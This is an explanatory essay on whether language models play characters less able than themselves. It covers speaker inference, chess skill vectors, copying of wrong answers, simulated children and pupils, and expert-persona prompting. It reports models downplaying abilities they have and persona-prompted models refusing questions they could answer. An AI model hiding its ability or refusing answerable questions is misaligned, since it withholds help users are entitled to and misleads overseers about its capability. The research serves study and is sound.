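The 2022 essay that supplied the term "simulator" quotes a user who told the AI to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. The user reports that the first thing it then produced was the correct answer. In one retelling, the user first asked the question directly, got a stupid answer, and then asked how a super-smart AI would reply. In both versions, the instruction contains no information about the question, so any knowledge in the answer must have come from the model.

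This would be the gap between model and character that Yudkowsky had in mind if the ordinary prompt had consistently failed and the new one had consistently succeeded. But the user reports only one success, without giving the question or the number of earlier attempts, and another try with the ordinary prompt might also have produced the right answer by luck. If someone asks a yes-or-no question of a model that only guesses, and regenerates a wrong reply up to three times, they will end up with a correct answer 15 times out of 16.

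These users routinely regenerated replies. One commenter on *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reran about one input in four or five and praised the coherence of the results. Another told GPT-3 that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blargs. The first reply defined a blarg as a hairy man in pink underwear and a schminky as an ugly person with no sense of fashion, which he took as proof of total understanding. Several further tries produced nonsense. He decided that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human. A model that reasoned unreliably, or one that could write funny definitions but not reason at all, would have produced the same mixture.

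The comments on the same post include a comparison of two GPT-3 conversations. A user told the model in one that it was a human woman, and in the other that it was an AI pretending to be one. He asked both the same long series of questions, many of them from the fictional Voight-Kampff test for exposing androids, and judged that the pretender did worse. One would expect this result if the model were writing a slightly unconvincing impostor. But he ran only one conversation of each kind, and he knew which was which when he judged them.

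Players also found that writing a character could improve the model's answers. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when asked directly, but players of AI Dungeon could get it to solve them by having a character work step by step. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* contains an early dialogue in this style, and one commenter there says that finding the right prompts was hard and that he almost quit several times. A later comment links to an article about the technique that *The Atlantic* published in April 2026. The character's cleverness may not be the reason for the improvement, because working in steps also puts intermediate results into the text, where the network can use them for the next step. Testing whether a "supersmart" speaker's intelligence helps would require giving the dull speaker as much space to work through the problem.

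## Why predicting text well can mean predicting a wrong answer

Nobody could tell whether John failed in AI Dungeon because the model was weak or because he was a struggling pupil. Whatever happened in his case, a general argument predicts that a good text predictor will sometimes write wrong answers to fit the speaker. It has four premises:

1. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next, whether or not that text is correct.
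2. The people who appear in text are often wrong, and some are wrong much more often than others.
3. The text before an answer contains clues about who is answering.
4. A predictor that uses these clues predicts better than one that ignores them.

A good enough predictor will therefore lower the probability of a right answer when the speaker seems unlikely to know it. The premise about training is true by the definition of log loss, and homework forums show that people are often wrong. The premises about clues are less certain, because the clues may be too faint to help, or the network may never learn to use them.

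### Adding up over possible speakers

A short formula makes the argument exact. A predictor that doesn't know who is speaking can consider each kind of speaker s, and weight that speaker's chance of being right by how probable the speaker is given the text so far:

P(right | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(right | s)

Suppose the speaker could be an expert who is right 98% of the time, an average pupil who is right 70% of the time or a struggling pupil who is right 10% of the time. Before any answers appear, their probabilities given the text are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance that the next answer is right is then 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.60.

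The speaker now gives two wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the predictor multiplies the weight of each type of speaker by the chance that such a speaker would make both mistakes. That gives 0.3 × 0.02² = 0.00012 for the expert, 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.036 for the average pupil and 0.3 × 0.90² = 0.243 for the struggling pupil. Dividing each product by their total gives new weights that sum to 1.

| Speaker | Chance of being right | Starting weight | After one wrong answer | After two wrong answers |
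|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
| Average pupil | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.303 | 0.129 |
| Struggling pupil | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.682 | 0.871 |
| **Chance that the next answer is right** | | **0.60** | **0.30** | **0.18** |

Two mistakes almost rule out the expert, and the chance of a right answer falls to 0.18. The predictor's own arithmetic is no worse than before. It needs some arithmetic to infer from the answer 32 that the pupil is weak, unless the teacher says in the text that 32 is wrong.

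This behaviour lowers log loss. Suppose the speaker is the struggling pupil, who is right 10% of the time, and treat "right" and "wrong" as the only outcomes. A predictor that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.10 × (−ln 0.98) + 0.90 × (−ln 0.02), which is about 3.52 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A predictor that gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 has an average loss of about 0.33 nats.

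Even without clues about the speaker, a predictor does worse if it puts nearly all its probability on the right answer. Over the original mixture of speakers, always giving the right answer a probability of 0.98 leads to an average loss of 1.56 nats per answer, compared with 0.67 for a probability of 0.60. A predictor that could identify the speaker every time would have a loss of 0.37, so clues about the speaker can reduce the loss by at most 0.30 nats per answer here. In real text, many wrong answers are possible, and a good predictor must also learn which ones people give. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry will say 32 rather than 57.

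### Any ability up to the model's own

The 2022 essay that supplied the term "simulator" claims more broadly that a predictive model can play agents with any goals and any degree of competence, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". Better prediction doesn't make the characters cleverer, because a model that is better at predicting a struggling pupil's answers predicts his mistakes more accurately.

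A character can't answer more reliably than the network can, for the same reason that a fictional genius can't give a better proof than the network can. Suppose the network can only narrow a hard sum down to two equally likely answers. When an expert in the text states the result, the network minimises its expected loss by giving each answer half the probability. Even if the text makes clear that the expert is right, the network will write the wrong number half the time.

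*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) attributes this limit partly to the fixed amount of computation a network does for each token, whereas planning programs often search through many branches for as long as they need. Writing out intermediate steps only partly gets around the fixed computation, because the steps use up some of the limited text the network can take in.

The phrase "not below" needs qualifying for yes-or-no questions. A model that can only guess will be right about half the time, so it can't write a character who is wrong 90% of the time.

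In a later comment, the essay's author illustrated the difference between model and character with an imaginary machine. When given a picture, the machine opens a window onto a parallel world that matches it and shows what happens there. If the people in that world do something stupid, the viewer would not blame the machine. He would try a picture of a place more likely to contain clever people, or run the same picture again, since many different worlds may match it.

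The author then explained where the comparison fails. The people behind the window have brains that are part of their own world, but a prompt contains far too little detail to hold a working mind. The network therefore does much of a character's thinking, and a character may be stupid because the model is weak at turning a description into thought. The author conceded that the essay had not emphasised this enough. Without the concession, a believer could blame any failure on the character.

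The comment also describes failures that have little to do with the character's ability. A repetitive prompt may send the model into a loop, and a prompt in an unfamiliar style may not bring out what the model knows. The mathematician in AI Dungeon who got stuck writing opening parentheses may be an example.

### Evidence that predictors infer who is writing

Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer the beliefs and aims of a text's likely author, and that these inferences affect what the models write. He demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next token in 10,000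 of these articles.

31% of the articles that the trained network generated were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A linear classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. That is about the best possible score if A and B are equally large, don't overlap, and each token is a whole proposition. Under those conditions, one in 16 articles by an author who believes everything will start with five propositions from the same set, and even a perfect classifier will misjudge them. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average over A articles, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

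Real writing is less tidy, but a 2017 experiment found a similar result. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron's value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

These networks inferred beliefs and attitudes rather than ability. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models treat reliability similarly, by grouping speakers with shared features into "personas" that help separate true statements from false ones. Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones, as one would expect if they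 had learned people's misconceptions more thoroughly. But a prompt describing a careful professor made the answers more truthful.

Andreas gives an example that closely resembles Sam and his teacher, from a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the text then explains why this is wrong. The model could clearly produce the right answer when it wrote Pat's wrong one, or at least a sentence later. But this is a single chosen example, and Andreas stresses that such inferences often fail.

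The strongest evidence comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks to predict the next character of text in the written moves of 16 million games between people. The larger network scored 69.6% against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. When each game started with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%. Karvonen then computed a "skill vector", the average difference between the network's internal states in games by strong and weak players. Adding this vector to the network's internal states raised its score after random moves to 43.2%.

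Twenty random moves look like the play of very bad players, and the network apparently continued as such players would. The skill vector contains no information about the board position, so the extra wins must have come from chess ability the network already had. The vector restored about half of the lost score. The rest may not have been recovered because some positions were too strange for the network or already lost. On a normal board, the same vector raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so it does more than improve the network's chess in general.

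Karvonen also trained a classifier to tell weak players from strong ones using the network's internal state. It was 90.5% accurate on ordinary games, compared with 69.3% for a similar classifier on an untrained network. It labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill, which fits the explanation, although the classifier had only two possible labels and was trained on human games.

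A predictor doesn't always use the clues it has. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that its base model chose almost the same moves when the prompt gave a different skill rating. Karvonen's network inferred skill from the moves, so a model may be able to recognise bad play without responding to a statement that a player is bad.

### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

The calculation with three speakers is an example of Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts the weights on competing hypotheses. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that language models do something equivalent when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest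 probability to "Polish". On this account, the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, in this case the link between names and nationalities, and predicts accordingly:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This has the same form as the speaker formula, with concepts instead of speakers and an integral instead of a sum. It is more general because the output can depend directly on the prompt as well as on the concept, whereas the speaker formula assumes that earlier answers matter only as evidence about the speaker.

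Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one's. This requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the errors caused by a list of examples looking unlike an ordinary document. The pupils' weights behave the same way. Each wrong answer divides the expert's weight, relative to the struggling pupil's, by 0.90/0.02, or 45.

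The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that a simple random process, a hidden Markov model, generated every document. The team tested the proof's predictions on a small synthetic dataset, where in-context learning did become more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. Larger networks also learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain. Neither the proof nor the experiments involved speakers of differing ability, so they support the form of the speaker formula but not its application to Sam. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical use, and aims to use the same account to explain why adding a vector to a network's internal state changes its output, as in Karvonen's experiment.

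### Speaker inference or copying

A network might also continue a run of wrong answers by copying the pattern, without estimating anyone's ability. Earlier answers would then affect the next one even if the speaker's ability were already known, contrary to the assumption in the speaker formula.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models lists of labelled items in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, with every vegetable labelled a sport, for example. After 40 such examples, the base model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. It increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had attached to each class, so its errors were not merely random.

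A few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, caused part of the effect. They attended to the labels of similar earlier items and made those labels more probable. Disabling five of them, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across 14 datasets, while disabling five random heads barely helped. Copying therefore explains a good part of the effect, and perhaps more than this, since other heads may be involved. But copying may be how a network predicts a person with false beliefs, since someone who believed that vegetables were sports would make exactly these mistakes.

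Experiments on models with further training also point towards copying. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into conversations with chat models, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. Even strong models' performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and they tended to repeat the wrong answers. A correct sample solution also made models converge on the same approach and ignore alternatives. Speaker inference doesn't explain this narrowing, because a correct solution gives no reason to doubt the speaker.

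In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave wrong draft solutions to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, though the strongest models lost less. It still fell substantially when the models were told that the draft was wrong. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, solutions written after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it. Someone who knows that a draft is wrong has little reason to imitate it. By contrast, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a pattern that both accounts predict: models make more mistakes as the error rate in their own earlier turns rises, and greater size doesn't fix this.

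Changing the speaker would help to separate the two accounts. Suppose the pupil gets two sums wrong and someone else answers the next one. If the model is inferring ability, the errors should lower only the pupil's chance of being right. His chance is 0.18, but the chance for a newcomer about whom nothing is known should be back near 0.60, and for a known expert it should be 0.98. If the model is copying a run of wrong answers, the newcomer should do about as badly as the pupil.

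The tester also needs a version of the scene in which the pupil's two answers are right. According to the speaker formula, the pupil would then have a 0.86 chance of getting the next sum right, so his errors lower his chance by 0.68. The same errors should barely lower the newcomer's chance.

Wrong sums could also suggest that the author of the whole text is bad at arithmetic or is writing a comedy, which would make every character less likely to answer correctly. Having the teacher correct both sums would show that the author knows the answers. The model might also be copying earlier errors only on lines that begin with "Sam". The tester could check this by switching to Sam's surname after making clear that it belongs to the same boy. If his answers improve, the model was tracking the name rather than the person.

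None of these experiments included such a test. The closest is *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), in which chat models took instructions from two partners in turn, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. When an instruction left something out, the models gave lower ratings for Lisa, by 0.6 points for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. When the instruction was complete, the ratings did not depend on the partner. The ratings therefore reflected, to some extent, who was unreliable and how, but the models were interpreting other speakers' words, not writing those speakers' answers.

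Karvonen's chess result is harder to explain as copying. Each move has to suit a new position, and the skill vector improved the network's play even though the 20 random moves were still in the prompt. So the best evidence for speaker inference comes from a small network that predicts only chess. In language models, there is stronger evidence for copying than for speaker inference.

### The people who appear in the training text

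Even if a model infers who is speaking, it learned about speakers from its training text, where they may not behave like people in the world. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes makes this point central to her criticism of the simulator description in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. She doubts that the description adds much to the statement that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data.

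Suppose someone prompts a model for the result of an experiment so expensive that nobody has run it. Barnes thinks the model might write what people would have written if they had put a made-up version of the experiment in the training data. This differs from what the word "simulator" suggests, which is that the model will work out what would happen. She also describes a prompt that contains only the title of a blog post and asks what the post says about the history of its field. The model summarises the post even though its text is missing. She suspects this happens partly because many training documents have lost text, such as text that was in an image.

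One reply argued that the simulator description adds something because it highlights that the training text comes from many different agents, so the model's behaviour should change with the kind of agent the context implies. This is a fair defence, but the speaker formula expresses the same idea without suggesting that the model simulates the world accurately.

A post from February 2023, *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, supports Barnes with an example from ChatGPT. The author asked ChatGPT for reviews of films that don't exist, written by characters known for telling the truth. The characters reviewed the films, although one might expect an honest character to admit that he has never heard of them. The post attributes this to the training text, which contains many opinions and few admissions of ignorance because people who haven't seen a film rarely reply when someone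 asks about it online.

This selection can be very strong. Suppose 1% of a forum's members have seen a film and half of them reply to a question about it, while only one in a thousand of the others does. About five in six replies will then come from people who have seen it. The speakers in the formula must therefore be the people who would speak at that point in a text, not everyone who fits the description.

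Several replies tried to defend the simulator description. One reader interpreted a request for a film review in the style of Spock, the *Star Trek* character, as asking what Spock would write after watching the film. Another suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where "The giant that came to tea" is a real film. Spock is already fictional, so it isn't clear why the film shouldn't be fictional too.

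These replies show that the request was ambiguous. A human ghostwriter would probably have invented a review too, so the example doesn't show that the model failed to portray a truthful character. But the reader who proposed the alternative world also thought that essentially any case could be reframed this way. That is a weakness, because if we can choose the simulated world after the model has answered, the description can fit any answer and so can't predict what the model will say. A fairer test would establish in the story that Spock has never heard of the film before another character asks him what he thought of it.

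## Experiments that describe the character as less able or more able

If a language model infers how able a speaker is, changing the description of a character should change how often the character is right. A younger child should do worse than an older one on the same question, and an expert should do better, as far as the model's own ability allows. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on chat models.

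A model can score lower without having followed the description. Suppose a story says that Sam forgets to carry. A model that follows this will write 32 for 17 + 25, but will still write the correct answer, 55, for 21 + 34, where there is nothing to carry. If it writes the correct answer, 42, for 17 + 25, the description has had no effect. If it writes 47, it has made Sam worse at arithmetic in a way the story didn't describe, perhaps because the prompt confused it.

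### Children who say where Maxi will look

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI chat models, play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. They gave the simulated children false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that other people can believe something untrue.

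In the change-of-location task, a parent tells a story with puppets. Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves for the playground, and his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi returns, the parent asks where he will look. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move. Three-year-olds often wrongly choose the drawer, where the chocolate really is.

In the unexpected-content task, the parent shows the child a candy box, asks what is inside, and opens it to show that it holds pencils. The parent then closes the box and asks what the child's twin sister will think is inside. The right answer is candy, but a child who can't set aside what she has just learned will say pencils.

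The researchers supplied the parent's lines and the model wrote all of the child's. They introduced the child in one of three ways:

- A plain prompt said that a transcript of a conversation between a child of a given age and a parent followed.
- An expert prompt told the model that it was an expert in child development and asked it to explain how children's understanding of other minds changes with age. It then had to use this explanation to continue the transcript.
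- A corpus prompt began with about 100 lines of a real child's recorded conversation and went straight into the task, without stating the child's age.

The team varied the sexes of the child and parent in the plain and expert prompts. With all three prompts, it also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. This gave 12 conversations with the plain prompt, 12 with the expert prompt and 30 with the corpus prompt for each combination of age, task and model.

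A coder sorted the final answers into right answers, typical childish errors (the drawer or the pencils), non-answers and other answers, such as "in the kitchen". This separates the mistake a young child makes from general confusion. Accuracy was the share of right answers among the right answers and typical errors combined.

### How well the simulated ages match real ones

Milička and colleagues chart accuracy by age and describe the trends without giving percentages. Both models were highly accurate when playing six-year-olds. In the change-of-location task, GPT-3.5-turbo was less accurate when playing younger children, roughly as the descriptions implied. GPT-4 was usually right in this task even when playing a one-year-old, so the description had little effect on its answers.

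The older children's correct answers show that GPT-3.5-turbo could also have answered correctly when it played the younger ones. The scene was the same for both ages, and it mentions the cupboard and the drawer without saying where Maxi will look. In the terms used for Sam's sum, the model had retrievable knowledge of the answer. The experiment can't show whether the right answer was active when a younger child gave the wrong one.

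GPT-3.5-turbo did much worse in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), where it was not playing a child. It solved only 20% of 40 newly written false-belief tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. But each task had eight versions, including some in which the person's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right. A model that got each version right 82% of the time, independently, would solve about 20% of the tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have remembered the answer about Maxi, since his story is famous and probably appeared in its training data. In that case, the model would still know the answer and be able to retrieve it, but this would be little evidence of how well it understands false beliefs.

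The researchers compared their results with published findings instead of testing real children. Those findings show that children improve rapidly between the ages of two and a half and five and a half, and that most answer such questions correctly by four and a half. The one-year-olds GPT-4 simulated were therefore years ahead of real ones. One of them answered the question about Maxi with "Cup-cup! Choco!" If "cup-cup" means the cupboard, the model imitated a baby's speech but gave the character an older child's understanding.

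The accuracy figures for the youngest children can overstate how often GPT-4 answered correctly, because they leave out irrelevant answers, which it gave mostly as a one-year-old. For example, if six of 12 babies babble, five correctly say "cupboard" and one says "drawer", their accuracy is 83%, although fewer than half gave the right answer. The groups were also small. Nine right answers out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from 43% to 95%, so the trend across ages is more reliable than the result for any one age.

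The simulated children's language also became more complex with age, measured either by the number of letters in their replies or by how far a computer could compress them. But most of the increase came between the ages of one and two, after which complexity levelled off. Real children's utterances keep growing, from one or two morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) at age one to about four at age four. Total letters and morphemes per utterance are different measures, but a plateau at two still poorly matches the gradual development that the researchers say the models reproduced.

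### A child's mistake that the model got wrong

A model can also fail to lower a character's ability because it works out the character's mistake incorrectly. In one conversation with the expert prompt, a child of about two says that Maxi will look in the cupboard. The model then adds a note that a two-year-old doesn't yet understand other people's beliefs and would therefore expect Maxi to look where the chocolate was last left, "i.e., the cupboard". But the chocolate was last left in the drawer, so the child's answer is right and the coding scheme counts it as a success. A high score for a young child therefore doesn't always mean that the model ignored the child's age.

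This prompt is demanding because, as Milička points out, the model has to play an expert who simulates a child simulating a friend's mind. With this prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy did not rise with the child's age as expected, but GPT-4 gave more childlike answers than it did with the plain prompt.

The corpus prompt helps distinguish speaker inference from copying. A recording of a toddler's ordinary chatter is unlikely to contain wrong answers to questions about Maxi, so a model that makes the child fail can't simply be repeating earlier mistakes. According to the paper's results section, the corpus prompt was the most effective one for simulating particular ages, but according to the abstract, GPT-4 was too accurate with it. From the conclusion, it appears to have worked well only for GPT-3.5-turbo.

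Even for that model, a long run of broken sentences might make the story harder to follow. Changing the speaker to a visiting adult would help test this too, because the adult should also do badly if the transcript has merely confused the model.

Anna Marklová, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2024), in *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds*, that GPT-4's post-training with human feedback had made even very young characters respond like adults. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-4 was also a stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of post-training. The team wanted to use GPT-4's base model, but it was not available.

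### Age in other tasks, and traits that should not matter

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had already found that the character's age had a large effect in a different kind of task. They asked ChatGPT to describe each of 196 kinds of car in 45 words as a person aged 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20. They removed the car's name from each description and used an image-recognition program to match photographs of cars to the descriptions. The program was right about 4% of the time with the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% of the time with the twenty-year-old's.

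ChatGPT clearly had information about the cars that it left out when playing a two-year-old. But this is a weaker kind of failure than Sam's wrong sum. A toddler who talks about the noise a car makes has said nothing false, and a description in simple words will omit details that help to identify the car.

The team also tested Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, on a gambling game in which the player chooses ten times between two options with unknown average payoffs. Older characters earned more up to age 20, and age made no significant difference between 20 and 60. Younger characters also explored more, as psychologists have found real children do.

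Some changes in ability had no basis in the character's description. ChatGPT tended to describe both birds and cars better when playing a white person than when playing a Black person, and Vicuna described birds better when playing a woman than when playing a man. Salewski and colleagues suggest that stereotypes in the training data may be responsible. A model that infers ability from text can learn the writers' prejudices along with real facts about two-year-olds. These failures therefore fit speaker inference, even though the model has no good reason to make these characters less able.

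### Pupils with a particular misconception

A faithful imitation is easier to tell from random error when the character is given a misconception rather than an age, because a misconception predicts particular wrong answers, while an age affects many abilities at once. In the table below, a pupil who forgets to carry and one who errs at random both get two of four sums right, so their scores alone don't distinguish them.

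| Sum | Right answer | Pupil who forgets to carry | Pupil who errs at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 42 | 32 | 47 |
| 38 + 46 | 84 | 74 | 84 |
| 21 + 34 | 55 | 55 | 53 |
| 52 + 16 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

A test that measures only accuracy would rate these pupils as equally good imitations of Sam. Education researchers have long catalogued the errors that misconceptions produce. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) mentions inventories of "mal-rules" (faulty procedures such as Sam's) and the wrong options in multiple-choice tests, which can help teachers identify and correct common errors.

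In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) used the link between misconceptions and answers to create training examples. Their method relies on cycle consistency, which means that it should be possible to infer a misconception from the answer it produces. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry when adding 17 and 25 gets 32, and someone who sees 32 can infer that mistake. An answer of 47 fails this check because it doesn't suggest that the pupil forgot to carry.

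Models trained on these examples more often produced the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to. They also got better at identifying misconceptions from wrong answers, and the wrong options they wrote for multiple-choice questions agreed more closely with those of experts. The improvement implies that the models often failed to produce the specified error before this training. Imitating a pupil is a separate skill from solving the problem, so a model may be able to do a sum correctly but not make the mistake that a pupil with a particular misconception would make.

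*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that such training is common in research on simulated pupils. This training limits what the results can show about Sam, because a model trained to make specific errors may produce them far better than one given only a description of a pupil.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that also covers how the pupil responds to teaching. A simulated pupil gives a wrong answer that comes from a misconception, gets feedback from a teacher and answers again. A faithful pupil should switch to the right answer only if the feedback addresses the misconception, and otherwise keep his answer or push back. If the teacher says that Sam left out the 1 from 12, he can correct his answer to 42. If she tells him to line up his columns, which he had already done, he should still say 32.

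This standard can expose a model that only repeats a wrong answer supplied in the prompt. If Sam switches to 42 as soon as the teacher mentions his columns, the model is solving the sum instead of following his misconception. The teacher's advice doesn't contain the answer, so the switch would also be evidence that the model could do the sum. But the standard is too strict if it allows no exceptions, because real pupils sometimes find their own mistake when a teacher sounds doubtful. A fairer test would compare how often simulated and real pupils correct themselves after the same unhelpful feedback.

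### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

All these experiments used chat models or models with special training. A chess study is closer to the base-model case, since its networks learned only to predict the text of human games. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

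They did so only at very low temperatures. Ordinary sampling at a temperature τ raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 40% of weak players would find the best move in some position, and the rest would split evenly among three blunders. A network that predicts these players perfectly would choose the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 57% at 0.5, and 99.7% at 0.1.

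A low temperature therefore acts like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their set-up, a perfect predictor can't beat the best player in its training data at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, it averages the players' choices, so its expected score is an average of their scores. A majority vote can beat the best player if the players make different mistakes.

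In games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to just under 40%. This gain came mostly from a small number of positions, and in some it was over five percentage points. The network chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Its training games had less varied moves in common positions, which may be why the vote helped less. The team also found that lower temperatures improved several pretrained language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but it did not compare those models with the people who wrote their training text.

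The chess result shows that a predictor can be capable of better play than any of the people it imitates. The researchers brought out this extra ability by changing the sampling, without changing the prompt or the character. Karvonen did something similar by using a skill vector to change the network's internal state.

Like a majority vote, a low temperature removes mistakes that vary from person to person but reinforces the mistakes that most people make. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the network will fall into it almost every time at a low temperature. In the same way, if most pupils like Sam answer 32, greedy decoding will make him say 32 on every run.

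Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, later classified the chess result as skill denoising, one of three ways a model can surpass its sources. In the second, skill selection, a model draws on whichever source is good at the task. In the third, skill generalization, it goes beyond what any single source could do. They used simulated experts with different areas of knowledge to identify several kinds of diversity in the training data that help a model surpass its sources. The earlier chess paper does not claim that the model gained new abilities, and says explicitly that removing errors from human play is not evidence of novel reasoning.

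### Telling a model that it is an expert

Salewski and colleagues found early evidence that describing a character's expertise can affect how accurately a model answers. They gave Vicuna questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and asked which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high-school computer science expert. Vicuna did best as an expert in the question's subject, next best as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in another field. This order held in all four broad areas of the test.

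The description affected Vicuna's accuracy, but the result doesn't show that Vicuna did better as an expert than it would have with no character. The neutral characters were a student, an average student, a person and an average person. Vicuna may do worse as an average student than as its usual assistant, and it may do worse at physics when playing a historian because a historian would. The experts' lead could therefore come partly from the other characters lowering Vicuna's accuracy. The differences were also less clear on subjects where Vicuna scored near chance, as one would expect if it knew too little about them for the character to matter.

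Later tests included prompts with no character and found less benefit from expert descriptions. Researchers at the Wharton business school gave six language models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that expert descriptions brought no consistent gain in accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. Asking the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six.

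Models given the role of an expert in the wrong field also sometimes did worse, and some declined to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Such a refusal may fit the description, since a lawyer can reasonably decline a question about quantum physics. But the user still doesn't get an answer, and if the same model can answer without the role, the refusal hides knowledge the model has.

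Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert descriptions could lower accuracy. Across four groups of MMLU subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a character, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. One example suggests that a model that answers wrongly as an expert could have answered correctly under another prompt. When asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral-7B, a small chat model, correctly answered 35/36 without a character (only a double one totals less), but as a mathematics expert it claimed that nine outcomes total less than 3.

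On MT-Bench, where another language model marks longer answers out of 10, the expert descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories, including by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains largely to format and style. For example, their science expert description added no facts to the answers but gave them a structure that the marking model scored higher.

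They also tested two models trained on the worked solutions of a stronger reasoning model. These models scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with every character, whatever the character's field. The extra text in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the expertise it described. A gain from an expert description counts as evidence of speaker inference only if it is larger than the gain from an equally long description of someone else.

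### Why the description may add so little

The careful professor on TruthfulQA and the "supersmart" AI gave early users of GPT-3 some reason to expect more from such descriptions, but the evidence was never strong. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, says that when language models first appeared, people assumed personas would help, but that "it matters less today".

The formula that sums over possible speakers suggests why. In the earlier example with an expert, an average pupil and a struggling pupil, stating that the speaker is the expert raises the chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.98. After post-training, a chat model's usual speaker is a capable assistant. If the three speakers then have probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the chance of a right answer is already 0.96, and the word "expert" can add only 0.02. Describing the speaker as the struggling pupil can still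 lower the chance to 0.10.

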